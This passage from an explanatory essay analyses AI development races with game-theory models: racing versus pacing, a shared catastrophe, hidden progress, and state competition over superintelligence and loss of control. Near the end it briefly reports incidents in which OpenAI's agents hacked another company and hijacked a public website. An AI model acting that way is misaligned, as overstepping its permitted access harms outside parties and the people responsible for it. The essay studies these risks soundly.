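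For example, suppose that members would lose half of what they have, on average, if the group failed, and that they give up a tenth by following the guideline. Suppose also that the group avoids failure if at least half of its members follow it. A member is then better off following it only if there is more than a one in five chance that their choice will decide the outcome. If each of the other members is as likely as not to follow it, that chance is 38 per cent in a group of four but 18 per cent in a group of 20.

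In the simulations, people tended to copy others who were doing better. Guidelines spread most easily in small groups, when following them required little sacrifice, and when people thought failure was likely and serious. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend approaching individual labs or professional bodies and not asking for too many things at once.

Their advice suits guidelines whose failure mainly hurts the group that ignores them. It is less useful against a disaster that would hit careful and careless labs alike, because every lab then belongs to the same group. But only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so this group is small too.

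### Racing for a prize that isn't worth it

A more recent model suggests that companies might race even if they all expected to regret it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that try to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it comes.

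Above a certain market size, the firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from any disaster even if it dropped out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose three companies each believe that AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. Each company would lose 100 in a disaster, and the winner would gain 100 from a safe AGI. Even the winner would lose 20 on average, so all three would prefer that nobody built it. But if two of them are going to race, the third has a 60 per cent chance of losing 100 whether it joins or not. Joining also gives it a one in three chance of winning the race, which adds about 13 to its expected payoff, so it joins.

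The size of the disaster makes no difference to this decision, because the expected loss is the same either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result about when companies deploy AGI, concluding that the scale of a shared catastrophe does not deter them. In the example, though, this follows from assuming that a third competitor does not change the chance of disaster. If a company's own speed adds to that chance, a bigger disaster gives it more reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough risk rules out permanent racing.

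Competition can also make companies too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may delay deploying a risky system so they can learn from a rival's experience with it, much as commuters leave a broken traffic light for someone else to report. A race to the bottom is more likely when being first brings a large advantage and when the firms' technologies are similar.

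### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Companies may race because they ignore the danger they create for one another or because they want to take the prize from one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure these two causes separately. Its model follows three labs from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field.

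Each of the three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5 per cent always goes to safety research, which adds to the lab's knowledge every month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value, and a lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it.

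Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. The delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25 per cent because the money comes later, an effect economists call discounting. If the lab delays alone, it loses another 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize falls, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But a lab that delays alone slows only one of the three sources of danger, so it removes a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. It will therefore delay alone only if a joint delay would cut the hazard by at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

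Under a common rule nobody falls behind, so a cut of 0.25 per cent is enough. The 8.3 per cent for a racing lab consists of 0.25 for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. The next table shows what happens if the labs race and if one or both of the last two parts disappear. (The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

| | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
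|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race but count all the hazard they add | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately but speed wins no prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets their pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement from a common rule. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33 to 6 per cent, which is 39 per cent of the same improvement. The two shares average 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other, since a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to the prize.

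Gan infers the size of the contest rather than measuring it. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, calculates that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain that much, and attributes the rest to the contest. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the figure is 25 per cent, the contest accounts for only 44 per cent of the improvement on average, and the hazard externality matters more.

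If the risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest can explain the assumed race. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, though the risk in a race at full speed should be higher than these general estimates. The model explains well how the two forces combine, but it can't show how strong either one is.

Adding labs makes the outcome worse, as adding herders did. Two labs would use 11 per cent of their computing power for capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four would use 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 per cent chance. This result agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and with most cases in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

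Less obviously, labs in the model would slow to the pace the common rule would set if each immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could then get ahead, and each would have to take into account the full danger of what it added to their shared knowledge. Real companies keep much of their research private, and publishing it would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

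### What the developers say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later passed 1,300. They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow too fast for people to understand or control the systems. It says that competition gives every company and country a strong reason not to slow down alone.

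The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped word the statement, according to *American AI Companies Fall Into a “Prisoner's Dilemma”* (ifeng Tech, 2026), a Chinese report based on a story by the American news site Axios.

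The statement is good evidence of what many people inside these companies believe. Those beliefs matter whether or not they are correct, because a developer that is sure its rivals will press on has reason to press on too, in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The signatories can also see better than outsiders how a rival's progress affects their own company's plans. But they chose to sign, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues', and those who added comments were speaking for themselves, not their companies.

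Competitive pressure can also be a convenient excuse for a company that wants to go fast anyway. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies' calls for regulation need not come only from public spirit, because common limits would also free them from having to sacrifice safety to keep up. Herders in a prisoner's dilemma would likewise vote out of self-interest for a fine on overgrazing. A company in the lead might have a less appealing reason to support a limit on everyone's speed, since it could protect the company's position.

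The statement also can't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a company would be worse off if it slowed down alone. To tell them apart, we would need to know what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down. In a stag hunt it would slow down too, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would try to pull ahead.

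## The case that a shared danger can make rivals hold back

A herder who overgrazes keeps the extra cow while the whole village shares the damage, but an AI developer that causes a disaster may lose its own business along with everyone else's. If the danger is large enough, a developer may prefer to hold back as long as its rivals do, which would make the race a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

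At least two chief executives of AI companies have indicated that they would favor a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought it would be very hard to get an enforceable agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this to mean that each firm would slow down, but only if its rivals did. The answers don't commit either company to anything, though, and a company that intended to race would also like its rivals to pause.

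Whether a shared danger makes a company hold back depends on how much the company itself stands to lose. Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both hold back and 8 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that racing by one or both companies brings a 40 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Each company's expected payoff then falls by 40 per cent in every case where at least one of them races.

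| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 1.2, 8.4 |
| **A races** | 8.4, 1.2 | 4.8, 4.8 |

Racing alone now brings 8.4, so A does better to hold back if B does. This is true whenever the chance of disaster is above two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent, because the lone racer's 14 is then worth less than the 10 each gets when both hold back. But if B races, A still does better to race, since A can't remove the danger by stopping. A would do better to stay out only if a second racer made disaster much more likely. For example, if the chance of disaster rose to 90 per cent when both raced, A would get 0.8 by racing and 1.2 by staying out.

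### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model companies that can react to each other over time.

Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing, and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is all the progress it has made so far. A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than a racing firm. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard that grows with the distance, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. (A constant hazard of 0.9 would leave about a 41 per cent chance of getting through one unit of time. The unit is arbitrary, so these numbers don't translate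 into years.)

A firm with capability *A*, whose rival has capability *B*, earns profits at the rate

*e*<sup>*αA* − *βB*</sup>,

where *α* is larger than *β*. In the paper's example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5. One more unit of its own capability then multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, and one more unit of its rival's divides it by about 2.7.

Suppose both firms slow from racing speed to *g*, which keeps the frontier on the threshold. Each firm's own slowdown lowers its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α*, but its rival's slowdown raises it by (1 − *g*)*β*. Each firm therefore loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in profit growth, or 0.5 in the example. A firm that slows down alone loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 1.

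These two costs are the cutoffs in the paper's main theorem. Because the hazard changes during a race, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give a race starting at the threshold the same value.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
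| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Below the lower cutoff, the danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown. Above the upper cutoff, a firm benefits from slowing down even if its rival never will. A firm that is slightly ahead can hold the frontier at the threshold until its rival catches up, and this short period of safety is worth more than the growth the firm gives up.

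Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. If *g* were 0.8, they would be 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing.

### A leader that could slow down

The paper works through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs. To put a value on each course, it adds up future profits, discounted at a rate of 3. If profits start at 1 and grow at a steady rate, they are worth

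1 / (3 − growth rate + hazard).

If two firms pace together from the threshold, their profits grow at 0.5 with no hazard, and each gets 1/2.5, or 0.4. If they race, their profits grow at 1 with a hazard of 0.9, and each gets 1/2.9, or 0.3448, so both would rather pace.

Suppose that one firm is on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader races at once, it gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it gets only 0.3396. Pacing gives the leader a brief period of safety, but it gives up its lead and ends up with less, so it races against a rival that always races.

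The same slowdown is worth about 0.370 if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up. On these figures, a leader that gave its rival a one in five chance of doing so would do better to slow down. The households with the well needed to be two-thirds sure of each other, but this leader needs less confidence because it can find out what its rival will do without losing much, and start racing again if the rival doesn't pace. With a lead three times as large, though, the leader would not gain by slowing down at once, even if it were certain that its rival would then pace.

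The chance to respond is essential here. Suppose each firm had to choose at the start between pacing forever and racing forever, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever anyone raced. The same formula gives these values.

| | B paces forever | B races forever |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces forever** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races forever** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The danger makes a race bad for both firms, but it isn't large enough to stop either from taking advantage of a rival that will never react. Pacing becomes an equilibrium when each firm can make its restraint depend on the other's. For example, both could pace until either departs from the agreed speed, then race forever. A firm that broke the pace would then get roughly 0.345 instead of 0.4 if its rival noticed immediately.

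Unlike the herders, these firms don't need to pay a guard, because each would choose to race anyway once the other had started. But after one firm cheats, both would be better off forgiving each other and going back to pacing. This weakens the threat of a race, because a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating.

The model also assumes that the firms agree about the danger. If one firm thinks the hazard is only 0.4, it values racing together at 0.417 and pacing together at 0.4, so it will race even though it knows its rival will follow. A single firm that is less worried can therefore start a race that the other wants to avoid.

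Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Models that are already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety work to catch up face the hazard without any growth in profits. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the two firms would race unless catching up took less than about 0.12 units of time, in which racing would have raised their profits by about 13 per cent.

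The argument also applies only to disasters that put both firms out of business. A company may have much less to fear from an accident that kills many people but lets the industry survive.

### How long a firm can hide its progress

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for this by assuming that a rival sees a model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm can therefore race in secret for a time *L*. When its rival notices and starts racing too, the rival's better models take another *L* to arrive, and by then the first firm has a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

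With a constant hazard of 0.9, breaking the pace is worth

0.417 − 0.072 × *e*<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>.

With no lag, this comes to 0.345, the value of an open race. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.417, the value of racing beside a firm that never reacts. It reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when *L* is about 0.61. If the lag is any longer, the firms can't keep up a joint pace, although both would still prefer it to a race. With a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheated would be earning about 84 per cent more than a pacing firm by the time its rival's response reached the market.

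The lag matters only when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, and above 1 they can keep pacing, regardless of how much they can see. Within that range, a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress, since this lets its rival pace safely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the research organization METR, could reveal this progress.

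### When knowing more makes a race worse

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and skill mattering twice as much as in the earlier table (μ = 2), the chance of disaster is zero in that case, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent when everyone's skill is public.

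The main reason for the disagreement is that these teams choose their level of safety only once. A team can't respond to a rival cutting corners, so no team has a reason to be careful in order to keep others careful. Teams can use information only to judge how careful they can be without losing the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and this prospect restrains both. The formula for hidden progress connects the two cases, because the longer a firm takes to see its rival's progress, the closer both firms come to choosing only once, and the less each firm's restraint can depend on the other's.

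The two papers also model different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what their rivals are doing. A careful lab may benefit from knowing that its rival has kept to an agreed pace, but everyone may be worse off if the lab also learns that the rival is only a few weeks behind. An evaluator with access to a company's best models would know both, so the effect of its work could depend heavily on which it passed on. Armstrong and colleagues warned, however, that secrecy about skill can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

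Fudenberg and Koh studied an intermediate case, in which a firm that stops racing cannot start again. If a stop is visible at once and the danger is high enough, a firm left racing alone would rather stop too. Knowing this, either firm can safely stop first. If news of a stop travels slowly, disaster may strike before the rival hears it. In their numerical example, racing forever can be an equilibrium when news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive.

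When the firms distrust each other, faster news that a rival has stopped can prevent both from stopping. Suppose each sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is the kind of firm that would ever stop. If the news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, they can still both stop on a date agreed in advance. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first is worthwhile because a willing rival will follow quickly.

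More transparency can therefore do harm before it does good. In this example, that happens only if each firm thinks the chance that the other is willing to stop is between about 7 and 12 per cent. Firms that trust each other more than that avoid the initial harm.

### States that fear losing control

Governments may have even more to lose than companies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to the view that the United States should build artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) before China does. The case for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if both assumptions are true, the race is extremely dangerous.

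If the winner of an AI race could overpower any army, a government that was falling behind might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. The project would be difficult to keep secret, and if spies could steal the results, the lead would disappear. A system that strong would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and racing would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they learned, the few people in charge could use it against their own country's democracy.

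Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. They infer that even far from perfect inspections could support an agreement. They also think a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that other countries could see them, although they concede that more efficient training methods might change this.

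Those payoffs assume that a state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it alone, which is what the argument has to establish. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely any of their dangers is, but they give an example of a state that races anyway. The state believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it would hold back only if something brought the second figure below the first.

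Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues try to work out how bad a disaster has to be to make rivals hold back in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which is a disaster for both. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from a disaster on the same scale.

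Take two evenly matched states, with nothing for the loser. At the paper's lowest level of technological uncertainty, racing against a state that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. If both pause, each expects 0.5. If one races alone, it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × *C*),

which falls below 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. From there up to about 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it expects a race. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Below 1.6, both race. These outcomes resemble those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, except that here a large enough danger produces a stag hunt even though the states choose only once.

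The loser's share also matters. If the loser still gets 0.3 from the winner's safe system, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while its rival races. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a disaster. The state that is behind races because it has little chance of winning otherwise. A safety-minded leader may therefore find that its own restraint does not persuade its rival to pause.

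Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious harm, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls, international declarations and the AI safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government thinks a disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad for it as a safe victory would be good. Much of the evidence is also about the United States and Britain, while in the model both rivals must be worried. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

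### When the rival will go ahead anyway

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, starts from the same shared danger and ends with a race. Two players are each ready to deploy AGI. Suppose that deploying costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize of 100 and the other gets nothing. A disaster costs each of them 200. A player that deploys first expects

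0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60.

A player whose rival deploys first expects −100. Each therefore rushes to deploy, although it expects to lose by doing so.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 20, where deploying first becomes better than coming second, to 220, where deploying becomes worthwhile in its own right. As in the earlier example with three companies, a bigger disaster deters nobody. If the loss from a disaster is 2,000 instead of 200, the two expected results are −960 and −1,000, still 40 apart, and the region extends to 2,020. A player that thinks its system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's has a further reason to go first, worth 20 when the loss is 200 and 200 when it is 2,000.

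The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would give both players 0. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one player waits, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster, so waiting can't reduce the danger. Fudenberg and Koh, Katzke and Futerman, and Roussel and colleagues differ from Tan in allowing a rival to hold back. His own comparison with nuclear weapons confirms that this assumption matters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike.

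Suppose the rival will also wait with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth −100 × (1 − *q*), which is better than −60 if *q* is above 40 per cent. If a disaster is worth −2,000, waiting is better whenever *q* is above 4 per cent. Once there is some chance that the rival will hold back, the size of the disaster matters a great deal, because a larger disaster makes waiting the better choice at a lower *q*.

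Among American companies, the chance that a company's rivals would all wait, *q*, is probably not zero. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace the frontier, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. But a company has to count on every one of its rivals. If it has five and they decide independently, each must be at least 83 per cent likely to wait for *q* to reach 40 per cent. The models that allow pacing make this look easier because they have only two players.

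Tan also expects inspections to work better early in a race than late. If they show that a rival is years from AGI, the leader has time to be careful. If they show that the leader is about to succeed, a desperate rival may deploy an unsafe system first. Pacing depends on the threat of a response, and near a finish line there may be no time left to respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models competition without a finish line, in which firms keep earning and competing until a disaster stops them.

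Tan's remedy for a final sprint is to share the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 200, suppose the loser is guaranteed 40 per cent of the winnings from a safe system. Deploying first then brings 0.5 × 60 − 100 − 10 = −80, and coming second brings 0.5 × 40 − 100 = −80, so neither player has a reason to hurry.

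## The case that the comparison misleads

Two herders sharing an open pasture keep more cattle than is good for either of them. It is less clear that AI developers are moving faster than is good for them or anyone else. Some critics think the present pace is about right, and others think developers face a dilemma only at certain levels of risk. Others accept that there is a problem but think fisheries are a poor guide to it, or that the companies complaining of a race would profit from an agreement to end it.

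### What delay costs

A company slightly ahead of its rivals may make enormous profits while one slightly behind goes bankrupt. Critics can accept that this speeds up AI development but doubt that it makes development much faster than society should want. Developers collect many of the benefits of AI and would suffer in a disaster themselves, so they have some reason to be careful. Governments also slow development through export controls, tariffs and regulation. Everyone bears the harm of that delay while the politicians who impose it get the credit, so externalities can also make development too slow.

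The cost could be very large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left without it. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the figure would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once then raises life expectancy if

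(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait for safer systems. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, waiting a year takes about 2 percentage points off that person's 80 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy a safe launch. The wait is worthwhile only if safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe by at least that much. On these assumptions, if the chance starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is just over nine years. Most of the delays Bostrom himself calculates are shorter than ten years.

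The best launch date also differs from person to person, whereas 60 animals was the best total for the herders as a group. Someone with ten years left to live would accept a year's wait only if it cut the risk by about 8 percentage points. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

He counts only people alive now, and says his results don't by themselves support any policy. In 2003 he argued that when future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will therefore find the 97 per cent limit far too high.

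Even for people alive today, Bostrom's results don't show that competition sets the right pace. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach artificial general intelligence quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it. A company with rivals close behind would find it very hard to wait. Many leaders of AI companies would probably like a year or two for testing at that stage, if nobody else could use the time to overtake them. So development could go at about the right speed for years and still be too fast between building the system and deploying it.

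Critics who see no gap between private and public interest argue that companies that wanted a joint slowdown but felt unable to stop alone would lobby for limits on everyone while going as fast as they could themselves. The critics saw no such lobbying, but the *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 came close to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a passage quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

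This counts against the view that the companies like the present pace, though the signatories of the July statement asked for tools to use if a slowdown became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Support was also not universal. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Companies might also want a joint slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety.

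### A dilemma only at some levels of risk

The computer scientist The Anh Han and three colleagues raised a more formal objection in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues 2019; published in a journal in 2020), where they asked when safety rules would help the competitors in an AI race.

In the basic model, two teams race through a series of steps towards a large prize. A careful team pays for precautions at every step. A team that cuts corners saves that cost and moves faster, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If both are equally fast, they share the prize.

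Suppose the race is short, so that only the prize matters, and cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast. The model counts winnings per unit of time, so a prize worth 100 to a careful team is worth 150 to one that cuts corners. The table shows what a team can expect.

| Chance of disaster from cutting corners | Both teams careful | Only this team cuts corners | Only the rival cuts corners | Both cut corners |
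|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

When the risk is 20 per cent, both teams cut corners and both are better off than if both had been careful, so a safety rule would only cost them money. At 60 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 and 90 per cent they are in a stag hunt, because each does best to be careful if the other is.

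Han and colleagues assume that teams tend to copy whichever approach is doing better. A team that is equally likely to face a careful rival or a reckless one gets 25 on average by being careful. Cutting corners brings about 34 when the risk is 70 per cent, so recklessness tends to spread, but only about 11 when the risk is 90 per cent. If *s* is the speed of a team that cuts corners, the teams need a rule only when the chance of disaster is between

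1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*),

or between 33 and 78 per cent in this example. With five teams the upper limit rises to 94 per cent, because it takes only one reckless team to beat all the careful ones.

In a very long race the final prize hardly matters, and teams may even be too careful. Suppose two teams split a market worth 4 at each step, precautions cost each team 1, and nobody checks whether teams take them. Two careful teams get 1 each, while two reckless teams get 2 each unless disaster strikes, so recklessness is better for both if the risk of disaster is below 50 per cent. But a team that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move does well against reckless teams once the risk is above 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, careful behaviour therefore spreads even though the teams would earn more by being reckless.

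These conclusions depend on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the teams' winnings. They also tried a version in which a disaster hurts the careful rival too, and the limits for a short race did not change. But they did not include losses to people outside the race. In the first row of the table, the two teams together gain 20 by cutting corners. A 20 per cent chance of a disaster that harms the public by more than 100 on the same scale would outweigh that gain. The model also leaves out any benefit the public might get from faster development. The model is therefore a good guide to failures that mainly hurt the company responsible, but a poor guide to the disasters that lead people to compare AI with a commons.

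The group later looked for rules that would help in the dilemma without doing harm elsewhere. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that punishing every team that takes risks can suppress useful innovation when the danger is low. Rewarding careful teams avoided this in several scenarios. But regulators often can't tell how dangerous a new technology is until people already use it widely.

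Han, Lenaerts and colleagues proposed a way around that difficulty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Two teams can promise each other to be careful, and a team that breaks its promise is slowed down as punishment. A team that refuses to promise isn't punished for taking risks, but the teams that favour promises will cut corners against it too, so it gains no advantage over them. In the simulations, risk-taking prevailed when the danger was low and caution when it was high, without anyone having to measure the danger first. When punishment was weak, some teams promised to be careful and then cheated.

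This would work less well against a shared hazard. A company that refused to promise could still cause a disaster for everyone, and the others would add to the danger by cutting corners in response.

### A few companies and perhaps one chance

A fishery may have hundreds of boats. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three dominant builders of the models that other firms rely on. Olson thought a small group might act together because its members would notice if one of them didn't help. By that reasoning, three companies should find it easier to agree than a thousand fishers would.

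Having few competitors doesn't guarantee success, however. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can remain in a race even when safety work advances almost as fast as they do. The group can also grow. According to Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), open-source and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind and give their models away. If the leaders paused for longer than that, they would need an agreement with the companies that had caught up.

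The blogger act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, thinks the comparison with fishing makes the problem look too easy. Overfishing reduces the catch, so a greedy crew's reward shrinks over time. Crews also meet every season, can punish one another, and can all see the fish disappearing. These conditions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But an AI company's lead may grow over time, the first to succeed may win permanently, and outsiders can't easily see a rival's progress or the faults in its models. Unlike the villagers of Törbel, who could correct their grazing rules over centuries, AI developers might not get a second chance.

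Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Damage from AI is now visible. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) mentions two recent incidents, one in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company and one in which they hijacked a public website. Such accidents can warn developers, much as a poor catch warns fishers, if they happen before a disaster too big to recover from.

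The first company to succeed may not win for good either. Some economists argue that AI is a natural monopoly, because models are expensive to train but cheap to run and because more users bring more data for improving them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. According to the blog *Schneier on Security*, new models lose their value within months, when better ones appear. If companies keep overtaking one another, they interact repeatedly, as fishers do, and each can respond when another speeds up. But rapid turnover also makes it harder for a company to hold back, because after a six-month pause customers may prefer its competitors' models to all of its own.

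act65 accepts that the prize may not be real, since a company gains little from a system it can't control and racing makes it harder to learn how to control one. Companies that believe this have stag hunt payoffs. They would have to reach that belief through evidence and argument, though, because the prize doesn't shrink by itself as a fish stock does.

The small number of companies also weakens the claim that nobody in particular is responsible. In the lake example, several dozen villagers each took one extra fish, and no single catch stood out. An AI disaster might come from one company's system, and people could name those who decided to release it. The executives could hardly plead ignorance, since many have publicly warned of the danger. They could say somebody else would have built the system anyway, but as Thompson argued about officials, that would excuse every one of them.

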